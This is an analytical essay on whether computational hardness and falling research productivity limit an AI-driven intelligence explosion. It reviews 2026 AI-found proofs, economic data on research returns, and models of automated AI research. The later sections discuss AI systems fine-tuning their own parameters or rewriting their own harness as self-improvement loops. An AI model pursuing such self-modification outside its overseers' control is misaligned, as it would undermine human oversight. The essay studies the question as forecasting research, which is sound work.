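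So the refutation gives a self-improving machine no useful new ability. It matters to the debate because it shows how weak some of the evidence for hardness was. Earlier that month an Anthropic model had supplied the crucial idea for refuting two other conjectures. One of them concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Experts had thought this took essentially n² steps for a list of n numbers. The new method takes about n^1.9992, which would save less than 2 percent of the steps for a list of a billion numbers.

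About two years earlier, Gasarch had written down his reasons for believing the 3SUM conjecture, and he published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main reason was that many people had looked for a faster method and not found one. Their failure is evidence about what people can find, but a poor guide to what a better researcher might find. Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its model found the core of the method with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

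Gasarch had a better reason for believing that P and NP differ. A fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP, including thousands that seem to have little in common. No comparable result existed for 3SUM, so the conjecture about it had less support to begin with.

### A proved limit on approximation

The Unique Games Conjecture is relevant to Gwern's reply that nearly perfect answers are often enough. It concerns a long list of equations, each of which gives the difference between two unknowns. The arithmetic wraps around after a fixed number p, like the hours on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, they are easy to solve, because guessing one unknown reveals the others connected to it. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that when only 99 percent can hold, even finding values that satisfy 1 percent is NP-hard for a large enough p.

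OpenAI released a proof of a theorem in October 2026, along with a computer-checked version. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, explains that the theorem makes it NP-hard, for many problems, to do even slightly better than a standard approximation technique.

Suppose we want to divide people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. A random division separates half of the pairs on average. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible result. The theorem implies that guaranteeing 88 percent for every group is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, no machine will find a fast method that does so.

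This supports Walsh's remark that rules of thumb have limits too. A critic can now cite a theorem, rather than a conjecture, that some approximations are as hard to find as exact answers. But the theorem concerns guarantees for every possible input, and a program may still get 99 percent of the best result on nearly every group that anyone actually wants to divide. The theorem also does not apply to every problem, and it does not change the result for the tour through almost two million places.

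### A floor for matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication combines two square tables of numbers into a third, and it takes up most of the computing time in neural networks. The method students learn takes about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows and n columns. Researchers lowered the exponent over decades, and by August 2026 Google DeepMind had reached 2.37117. In October OpenAI reduced it to 2.25, or 9/4.

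The following month OpenAI proved that the exponent cannot be lower than 2.25. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), any procedure that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Gasarch had thought 2.25 might be the best possible exponent but had never considered that somebody might prove it.

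Unlike NP-hardness, this floor does not depend on whether P and NP differ, and it concerns an operation central to AI. It still leaves a lot of room for faster methods. For a table with 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, so in principle the number of steps could fall by a factor of a thousand. If the exponent had turned out to be 2, as many researchers expected, the reduction would have been only ten times greater.

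In practice, AI developers may get none of this. Gwern mentions an earlier method with an excellent exponent that is faster than the usual ones only for tables too large for any modern computer. A minimum amount of computation for one operation doesn't limit how much a system can achieve with it, because a better design might need fewer or smaller multiplications. The proof also does not cover procedures that work directly on binary digits, which might conceivably be faster.

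### P versus NP is still open

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained solutions to 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, and that the model had solved less than 10 percent of the problems it tried. Aaronson reported that it tried about 4,000 and used an average of about three hours of heavy computing on each one it solved.

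In November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Researchers had considered it a warm-up for the main question since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for an n-by-n table of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than the proofs show is necessary, so nobody yet knows how hard even this problem is.

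Fortnow advised his readers in December not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon, because he thinks a solution needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. In 2022 he also thought that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and he admits that he failed to imagine it would be finding the proofs itself within five years.

The mathematics results are evidence that machines can make progress on computationally hard problems. Fortnow explains that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one. Finding proofs is thus a hard problem in the technical sense, and presumably remains one in the worst case. AI systems have found hundreds of important proofs anyway. Gwern quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold's prediction that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work".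 Many problems remain unsolved, so he may still be right, but machines now do some of that work.

### Whether designing better AI is a hard problem

A modest form of the complexity argument is correct. No machine can solve undecidable problems in general. If P and NP differ, as most experts believe, no machine can quickly find perfect answers to every NP-hard problem, and for some of these problems no machine can quickly find even good approximations in the worst case. A forecast that depends on unlimited computing ability, such as one in which a machine exactly simulates every molecule in a human body, is therefore wrong.

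The stronger claim, that hardness will keep machines close to the human level, fails because people face the same limits and are nowhere near them. People do not solve large travelling salesman problems exactly either. Computers already beat people at chess, Go and predicting protein shapes, all of which are hard in their general form.

Nobody has proved that designing better AI is NP-hard. A proof would first need a precise definition of the problem, including what counts as its size and what counts as a solution. Adams himself insists that "intelligence" has no technical definition. If he is right, no theorem can show that raising it is hard. Naam's suggestion that it might be exponentially difficult is an analogy with chemistry, and one of the examples in that analogy has since turned out to be easier than he implied.

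The closest thing to a relevant theorem is a 1988 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of even three artificial neurons can fit its training data perfectly. Developers can still train networks with many billions of parameters because they don't need the best possible network, only one that is better than the last. The theorem doesn't show how much more work each improvement takes, and the evidence for that has to come from the history of research.

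## Evidence that research needs ever more effort

Economists have records, some going back decades, of how much research went into better chips, crops and drugs. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, used them to ask whether a given number of researchers still produces as much progress as it once did. (Jones is the economist behind the 1995 equation with the exponents λ and β.) Their method starts from a simple relation:

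growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the percentage improvement per researcher per year. If 1,000 researchers raise a crop's yield by 2 percent a year, and it later takes 20,000 to achieve the same yearly gain, research productivity has fallen to a twentieth of its earlier level.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. This accounts for better-paid scientists and expensive equipment, which a headcount would miss.

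| Field | Period | Measure of progress | Fall in research productivity | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s to 2000s | Growth in output from given labour and capital | 41-fold | 5.1% |
| Computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn | 1969 to 2009 | Growth in yield per acre | about 50-fold | 9.9% |
| New drugs | 1970 to 2015 | Number of new drugs approved | 5-fold | 3.5% |

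The clearest figures are for computer chips and cover research at Intel, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than two dozen other companies. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 percent a year, so the whole fall in productivity comes from the 18-fold rise in research effort. Research effort to develop better corn seed rose about 23-fold, while yield growth slowed by about half. The United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its overall economic growth steady.

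The evidence from medicine is more mixed. The productivity of drug research hit a low around 2007 and then partly recovered. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. Each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one by 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy's review of this evidence, rightly includes the qualification "mostly" in its title. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, who found that research productivity had also declined outside America, in China and Germany.

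Research counts as getting "harder" here if it takes more researchers to sustain the same percentage rate of growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reasonably questions that benchmark. Research became far more productive if measured by the number of transistors added. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so by the end each researcher was adding roughly 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as at the start. Percentages are still the right unit for testing a forecast of exponential growth, because exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate.

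### Steady progress from a growing workforce

Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or 21 or 22 times over the period. Since research effort rose 18-fold in that time, each doubling took on average about 14 percent more research than the one before. In the same history, a critic can point to the rising effort as a brake, and Kurzweil can point to the straight line on his chart.

We can estimate how much the brake would have slowed progress if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. We assume that doubling the researchers always doubles the pace, and that each doubling of the transistor count takes 14 percent more work than the last. The count would then have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold. By that time each doubling would have taken nearly eight years, and later ones would have taken longer still.

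The strength of the brake varies greatly between fields. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1, which means that at a steady pace, each doubling of productivity takes 8.6 times as much research as the one before. For chips, the same calculation gives a β of about 0.2. A thousandfold improvement at a steady pace would take about four times the research effort for chips and about two billion times for the whole economy.

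Some of that gap comes from the choice of unit. Halving the width of a transistor quadruples the number that fit on a chip. If we measured chips by width instead of number, each halving would take 31 percent more research than the one before, compared with 14 percent for each doubling of the number. This change still leaves the β for chips far from that of the economy as a whole, but it is a reason not to apply one field's β to another.

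### Thorstad's argument and the automated workforce

Thorstad uses this evidence against the singularity hypothesis. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and shrewder. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad concedes that falling productivity may not stop research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. But an intelligence explosion requires many rounds of improvement, and he argues that even a small decline becomes very large when compounded over all of them.

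The drug figures somewhat overstate Thorstad's case. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a drug works, which made each approval more expensive whether or not good ideas were scarce. Jack Scannell and colleagues, who compiled the figures, also pointed out that a new drug has to beat all the old ones, which become cheap when their patents expire, and this second problem does look like Thorstad's pond.

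Whether compounding makes the required effort "very large" depends on the field. With the chip industry's β, ten doublings in a row take four times the effort, which is a small increase for an industry that has already increased its effort 18-fold. With the economy's β, ten doublings are not feasible. Thorstad's argument requires AI research to have a β as high as the economy's, or close to it, and his examples do not establish that it does.

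Defenders of the explosion can also accept everything Bloom and colleagues found and reply that the AI research workforce could grow much faster than the human one. The human research workforce cannot outgrow the population forever, and each researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas anyone with a spare chip can copy an AI researcher in minutes. In Jones's equation, with fixed exponents, the long-run rate of progress is proportional to the workforce's growth rate. Research effort on chips grew by about 7 percent a year. Under this equation, if it had doubled every year instead, which is about ten times as fast, transistor counts would eventually have doubled every ten weeks.

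Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that human research slows partly because people must master so much knowledge, and that AI systems would be better at holding it, but he insists that fishing out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He is right, and the reply doesn't deny it. But he also says in a footnote that falling research productivity describes what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI systems could supply. So falling productivity by itself cannot rule out an intelligence explosion.

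The reply is weak at the ten-week figure, because nobody could build chip factories at that pace. Thorstad notes that a new plant costs billions of dollars, that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing more of them into a circuit risks overheating it. Jones's equation includes researchers and ideas but not factories. A workforce of AI systems also needs chips to run on, so it can double every year only if the supply of chips does, or if the software becomes more efficient. More efficient software depends on AI research, which is therefore the critical case, and economists have estimated its returns separately.

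### Patents

Critics of the singularity also often cite older and weaker evidence. In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, used about 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology to calculate the rate of innovation per person worldwide. That rate peaked in 1873, and American patents per person peaked in 1915. Huebner projected that by 2024 the rate of innovation would have returned to its level in the Dark Ages.

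That was a bad forecast because a history book gives the safety pin and the computer one line each, and its editors cannot yet know which recent inventions will matter. World population also grew most in countries with few laboratories, which lowers the ratio without making ideas harder to find.

Patents per technical worker would be a better measure than patents per head. Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Joseph Tainter calculated something close to it in 2010 and found that patents per inventor had fallen by about a fifth since 1974, mainly because more people were sharing each patent. We would expect this if specialists increasingly have to work together, as Allen and Greaves said, but also if companies became more willing to list people as inventors.

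A more recent study of American companies' patents over 45 years suggests otherwise. It found that the average number of patents per unit of research was increasing, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026). Companies whose patents grew faster also raised their labour productivity faster, and this link was fairly steady over time. An earlier version of the study, posted on Marginal Revolution in 2025, found little evidence that high-quality patenting was declining across all firms.

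The patent study challenges the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper, but their numbers less so. They measured how much growth research brings, and the patent study accepts that growth has become harder to get. The dispute is over whether ideas have become harder to have or harder to turn into growth. But a patent is a legal claim, and companies can file more of them to keep rivals away. If the average patent now covers a smaller advance, each researcher could be producing more patents but fewer ideas. I would not rest either side's case on patent counts.

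### Empires and milestones

Tainter's better-known argument, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), is that whole societies solve problems by becoming more complex, with more officials, soldiers and specialists, and that each addition eventually brings less benefit than the last. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves in plunder. Later emperors had long borders to defend and little left worth conquering, so to pay for defense they reduced the silver in their coins until there was almost none.

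Tainter's theory may well be right about Rome, but it is mainly about the cost of running institutions. Discovery is different because an idea, once found, can serve everyone at little further cost, while a state must pay to garrison its frontier every year. Tainter also allows that a new source of energy can reset the process. His theory is still relevant to AI because costs matter in research too, and a programme that is making steady progress can stop when its backers no longer think the next result is worth the money.

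In 2002 Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, assembled 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all were equally important and that a shorter gap between milestones meant a faster rise in complexity. The results fitted an S-shaped curve that was steepest around 1990. If that is right, change has been slowing for more than thirty years. Kurzweil used lists of milestones that Modis had collected to argue that change is accelerating.

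They could both do so because, early on, an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. When the S-curve has reached 5 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 5 percent higher. At half the ceiling the exponential is twice as high, so only the last few points distinguish the two. Those are the most doubtful points in Modis's data, because nobody agrees on what the great milestones of the past thirty years are, and leaving out one or two lengthens the gaps between milestones.

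For a 2025 update, Modis used ChatGPT to help distill his milestones. That may remove some of his own preferences, but it doesn't provide independent evidence. A language model learns which events are important from what people have written, and they have had more time to write about older events such as the printing press. Modis is right that exponential trends usually turn into S-curves eventually, but we can't tell from his data when this one will.

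### Theoretical physics

Walsh mentioned theoretical physics as a field where problems may be getting harder faster than researchers can keep up. The Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity, took its present form in the mid-1970s, and no deeper theory has replaced it. Meanwhile, experiments have become much larger. Ernest Lawrence's first working cyclotron, an early circular particle accelerator, was about 11 centimetres across in 1931. The Large Hadron Collider, which found the Higgs boson in 2012, almost fifty years after physicists predicted it, fills a tunnel 27 kilometres long.

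"Stalled" is too strong for physics as a whole. In 1998 physicists discovered that neutrinos have mass and that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and in 2015 they detected gravitational waves. Fundamental theory has advanced little in the past half-century, but there are at least two explanations. The remaining problems may be too hard for human theorists, or theorists may lack the data to choose between their ideas. A more intelligent machine would help much more in the first case than in the second. Two open problems about black holes were of the first kind, since Claude Fable 5.2 solved them without any new observations.

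### What AI proved in mathematics

Mathematics needs no accelerators, so it is a purer test of whether hard problems stay hard as ability increases. The Riemann hypothesis was its most famous open problem. There are 25 primes below 100, and they become rarer among larger numbers. A formula approximates how many there are up to any point. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line. His conjecture gives the best possible bound on how far the true count of primes can stray from the estimate (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

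On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. There is no paper, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

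AI had already proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros all lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region known to contain them. Human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but like the long failure to find a faster method for 3SUM, this showed only what people had managed. Every figure in Bloom and colleagues' study has the same limitation, because all the researchers it covers were human.

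But the proof was not easy for the machine either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So some problems took hours, while this one took months with an expert in charge. Thorstad's pond analogy therefore applies to machines too, though the difficulty of a problem differs between machines and people.

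The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres mentions, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Hardly any person could master all of that, which supports the view that machines can escape part of the complexity brake.

We cannot calculate research productivity from the mathematical results alone. We would also need to know the computing effort behind each result and have a way to compare the results, over several years. A new kind of researcher entering an old field should do very well at first, even if it never does as well again. Cancer research, for example, had a good decade before its productivity fell. The effort needed to solve the next few hundred problems will be more informative.

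Research may also be limited by how quickly people can understand new results. Torres notes that Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof. Mathematicians have started, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it. Until they have distilled the ideas, people will find it hard to use them on other problems. A machine might be able to do so sooner, since it can search the code directly.

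### Fields that depend on slow experiments

Checking the Riemann proof took about a day, but finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks takes years, because the patients have to live through them. Thorstad borrows an argument about such slow steps from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be made as fast as we like and the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and seven of those are clinical trials, a machine that did all the other work instantly would shorten the wait to seven years, a useful gain but far smaller than the one in mathematics.

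That calculation assumes that the machine runs the same trials as before, only sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if no trial ran faster. Intelligence can replace some experiments by choosing better ones. Even a perfect success rate, though, would yield only about ten times as many drugs as now. Good predictions also need data, as AlphaFold 2 did.

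Slow steps in research can sometimes be done faster than people assumed. Plant breeders used to get one or two generations of wheat a year. In 2018, researchers reported getting up to six by keeping the lights on for 22 hours a day. Other techniques may shorten the cycle further, but growing wheat will still take time.

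## Whether AI research can outrun its own rising difficulty

Unlike medical or crop research, research on AI software runs its experiments on computers, and developers can use a better system in the next round of research almost as soon as they have one. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) therefore focus on this loop. They call the possible result a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms, data and code faster and faster while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. Better chips would add to the effect, but chip factories take years to build.

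Problems in AI research get harder too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that can't be repeated. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

### Returns to research effort

Let A be the level of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives

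growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

where c is a constant, the top of the fraction represents research and the bottom represents difficulty. While people do the research, growth slows unless companies hire fast enough to keep up with the difficulty. Once AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, because more efficient software can run more researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ / A^β.

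Economists call the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates; if it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same percentage rate; and if it is below 1, progress fades. In the table, λ is always 0.75 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

| | r = 1.5 (β = 0.5) | r = 1 (β = 0.75) | r = 0.75 (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.1 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
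| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.2 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

The two outer columns begin much alike, since the first two doublings take 22 months in one and 26 in the other.

When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Economists can therefore estimate r from history without knowing λ or β separately. If λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues' figures give an r of about 0.3 for the American economy and about 5 for computer chips. But their measure of research effort includes equipment as well as people. An AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would have a lower r than this method gives, because only the number of researchers would be growing.

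A great deal could still change if r is below 1, because r does not measure the jump in research effort when AI research is automated. That jump could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens to work on tasks for up to eight hours. If AI systems as good as expert researchers cost no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI could have the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

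Suppose the jump made progress only ten times as fast at first, with r at 0.75. The first doubling would take about five weeks instead of a year. If it met no other limit, software would improve ten-thousandfold in a little under five years before the pace fell back to one doubling a year. Progress could therefore look very much like an explosion even if the sceptics are right about r.

### Estimates from past AI research

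In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each subfield, and progress by earlier estimates of how quickly software improvements had reduced the compute needed for a given performance.

The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Language models have the highest, at 1.89, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Computer vision has a central estimate of 1.26, but its interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, the interval is 0.38 to 2.71, which is compatible with anything from progress that fades quickly to sharp acceleration.

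Papers are a poor measure of research effort. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision, so a count of language papers misses part of the research behind them. Including academic work from other subfields would probably raise r, because academia has grown more slowly than the AI companies, so effort would have grown more slowly for the same progress. The measure of progress is also crude, since it is a single average growth rate for each subfield.

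Other problems suggest that the estimate of r is too high. Companies used far more compute each year over the period the data cover, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because of that growth. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales produced a 2,700-fold gain, leaving only about 2.6-fold for changes that help equally at any scale. If new ideas mostly help when companies scale up, a fixed stock of chips would yield much less progress than the historical record suggests.

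Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and spending from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and people for one-third, r is about 0.96. This is just under the threshold, whereas the estimate for language models based on the number of papers was well over it.

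The estimates also all use how efficiently developers can train a model, although the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Better training might produce smarter AI researchers instead of more of them, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers would match one smarter one.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's averages to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, when software is roughly 370 times as good as at the start.

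The calculation assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time training efficiency has recently taken to double through better software alone. The later doublings take 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, and the whole acceleration takes about 17 months. By the end, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. These figures depend on r staying the same and on nothing else slowing progress.

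Of the poorly measured inputs to the calculation, λ affects the result most. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually put λ below 1, and Ho and Whitfill say the data are not enough to estimate the two exponents separately. Their ratio, r, determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but halves the difference between them, and progress would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

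Chan and colleagues' figure is cautious in leaving out the initial jump in the workforce, but much too generous in relying on an equation that sends software quality to infinity at month 19, two months after progress has become ten times as fast. They acknowledge that such models break down at extreme levels of research effort. Economists developed them for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation would let infinitely many brilliant researchers make infinite progress in five minutes, when in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

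### Compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, adding researchers leaves less computing power for each one. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Ho and Whitfill use a standard economic formula in which people and compute can partly replace each other, and they weight compute by its share of research costs. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute's share was 59 percent. Counting only research staff and including their equity raises it to about 75 percent. With a share of two-thirds, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute achieves only as much as increasing both by about 26 percent. This cuts r to a third of its estimated value, or 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision. All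 three of their adjusted estimates are below 1.

That number is probably the most damaging one for the case for an intelligence explosion, and it comes from the same researchers whose estimates supporters cite. It depends on the assumption that a company's budget shows how useful each input is, which is reasonable for small changes in a competitive market but much less reliable for a change from thousands of researchers to millions.

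If people and compute replace each other less easily, there is a limit to how fast software progress can get. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought considers a formula of this kind. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast as today. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, progress would then slow, because research effort could rise no further while ideas kept getting harder to find. Even so, 30 years of progress in the first year would be a large gain.

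The little direct evidence is contradictory. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined how AI companies balance compute against staff, and their result depended on how large a useful experiment has to be. Researchers can replace compute fairly easily if small experiments are enough, but researchers and compute are strong complements if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion is impossible in the second case.

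Suppose a useful test takes a hundredth of the compute of the largest training run, and a company spends as much compute on tests as on that run. It can do a hundred tests, whether it has a thousand researchers or 20 million. More efficient algorithms do not remove this limit, because they make the largest run more powerful as well as each test, and tests must become more powerful along with the largest run to stay useful.

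Developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones. An AI workforce might get better at such predictions, choose its experiments more carefully or find ways to run them with less compute. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how well improvements found at small scales carry over to larger ones. Only a few companies have enough chips to run that test at the largest scale.

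### Data, stubborn tasks and training time

AI systems have learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of this text will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. Developers increasingly train models on the models' own successful attempts at problems, which works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

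AI research is fairly well suited to this kind of learning, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model improves. A shortage of data might therefore hinder the loop less than it limits how useful the resulting systems are in fields such as biology.

Some research tasks may also resist automation. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which research resembles picking apples and AI can reach only up to a certain height. AI picks the low apples quickly and without help, but after that more AI pickers add little, and the company has to pay people to reach the rest. AI research can therefore be autonomous and still have steeply diminishing returns until AI can do all of the tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks,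 but that model includes automated hardware research as well as software. Nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last.

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, each doubling of software quality from the third onwards takes less than three months, and only about two weeks by the time progress is ten times as fast. At that pace, developers would have to make several doublings' worth of improvements within a single training run, or make them without a training run.

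Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several feedback loops besides training a new model from scratch. An AI system could fine-tune its own parameters or rewrite its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. These loops should be much quicker than training a new model, though more efficient training would shorten that loop too. But a better harness cannot make up for every weakness in the model, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

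### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

The equation for r treats research effort as a single quantity, so a large enough number of weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would hardly change the world.

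Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing. The model holds the stock of chips and the number of human researchers fixed. In the model, a software-driven explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

Suppose first that AI can do nine-tenths of research tasks and never learns the rest, however cheap it becomes to run. If the tasks cannot replace one another at all, research becomes at most ten times as fast, by the same arithmetic as in Thorstad's argument about slow steps. Tadepalli's central estimate allows some replacement, which raises the limit to about 370 times. Research effort is still limited, so growth eventually slows as ideas become harder to find.

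Suppose that AI keeps learning new tasks but never becomes more efficient. A company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 9,000. As AI learns more tasks, the company can use those chips more flexibly, but it also spreads them over more work, so its total research effort never exceeds that of 10,000 people. Once that effort stops growing, it cannot sustain even exponential progress, let alone an explosion.

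Each kind of progress has its own version of r. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles per doubling of effort. Both have to exceed 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines how progress changes.

Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 in the logarithmic rates that economists use.

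Capability takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of research tasks:

1. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
2. Long tasks make up a fairly small share of the work in METR's collection. Judging by their distribution, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do.
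3. Software accounts for about 46 percent of the growth in time horizons, and the rest comes from more compute, which the model holds fixed.
4. After an adjustment for how well tasks can replace one another, the capability returns are 3.45.

Both conditions hold at these central values, though the first barely does. Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from a plausible range.

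| Conditions that hold | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so an explosion follows | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

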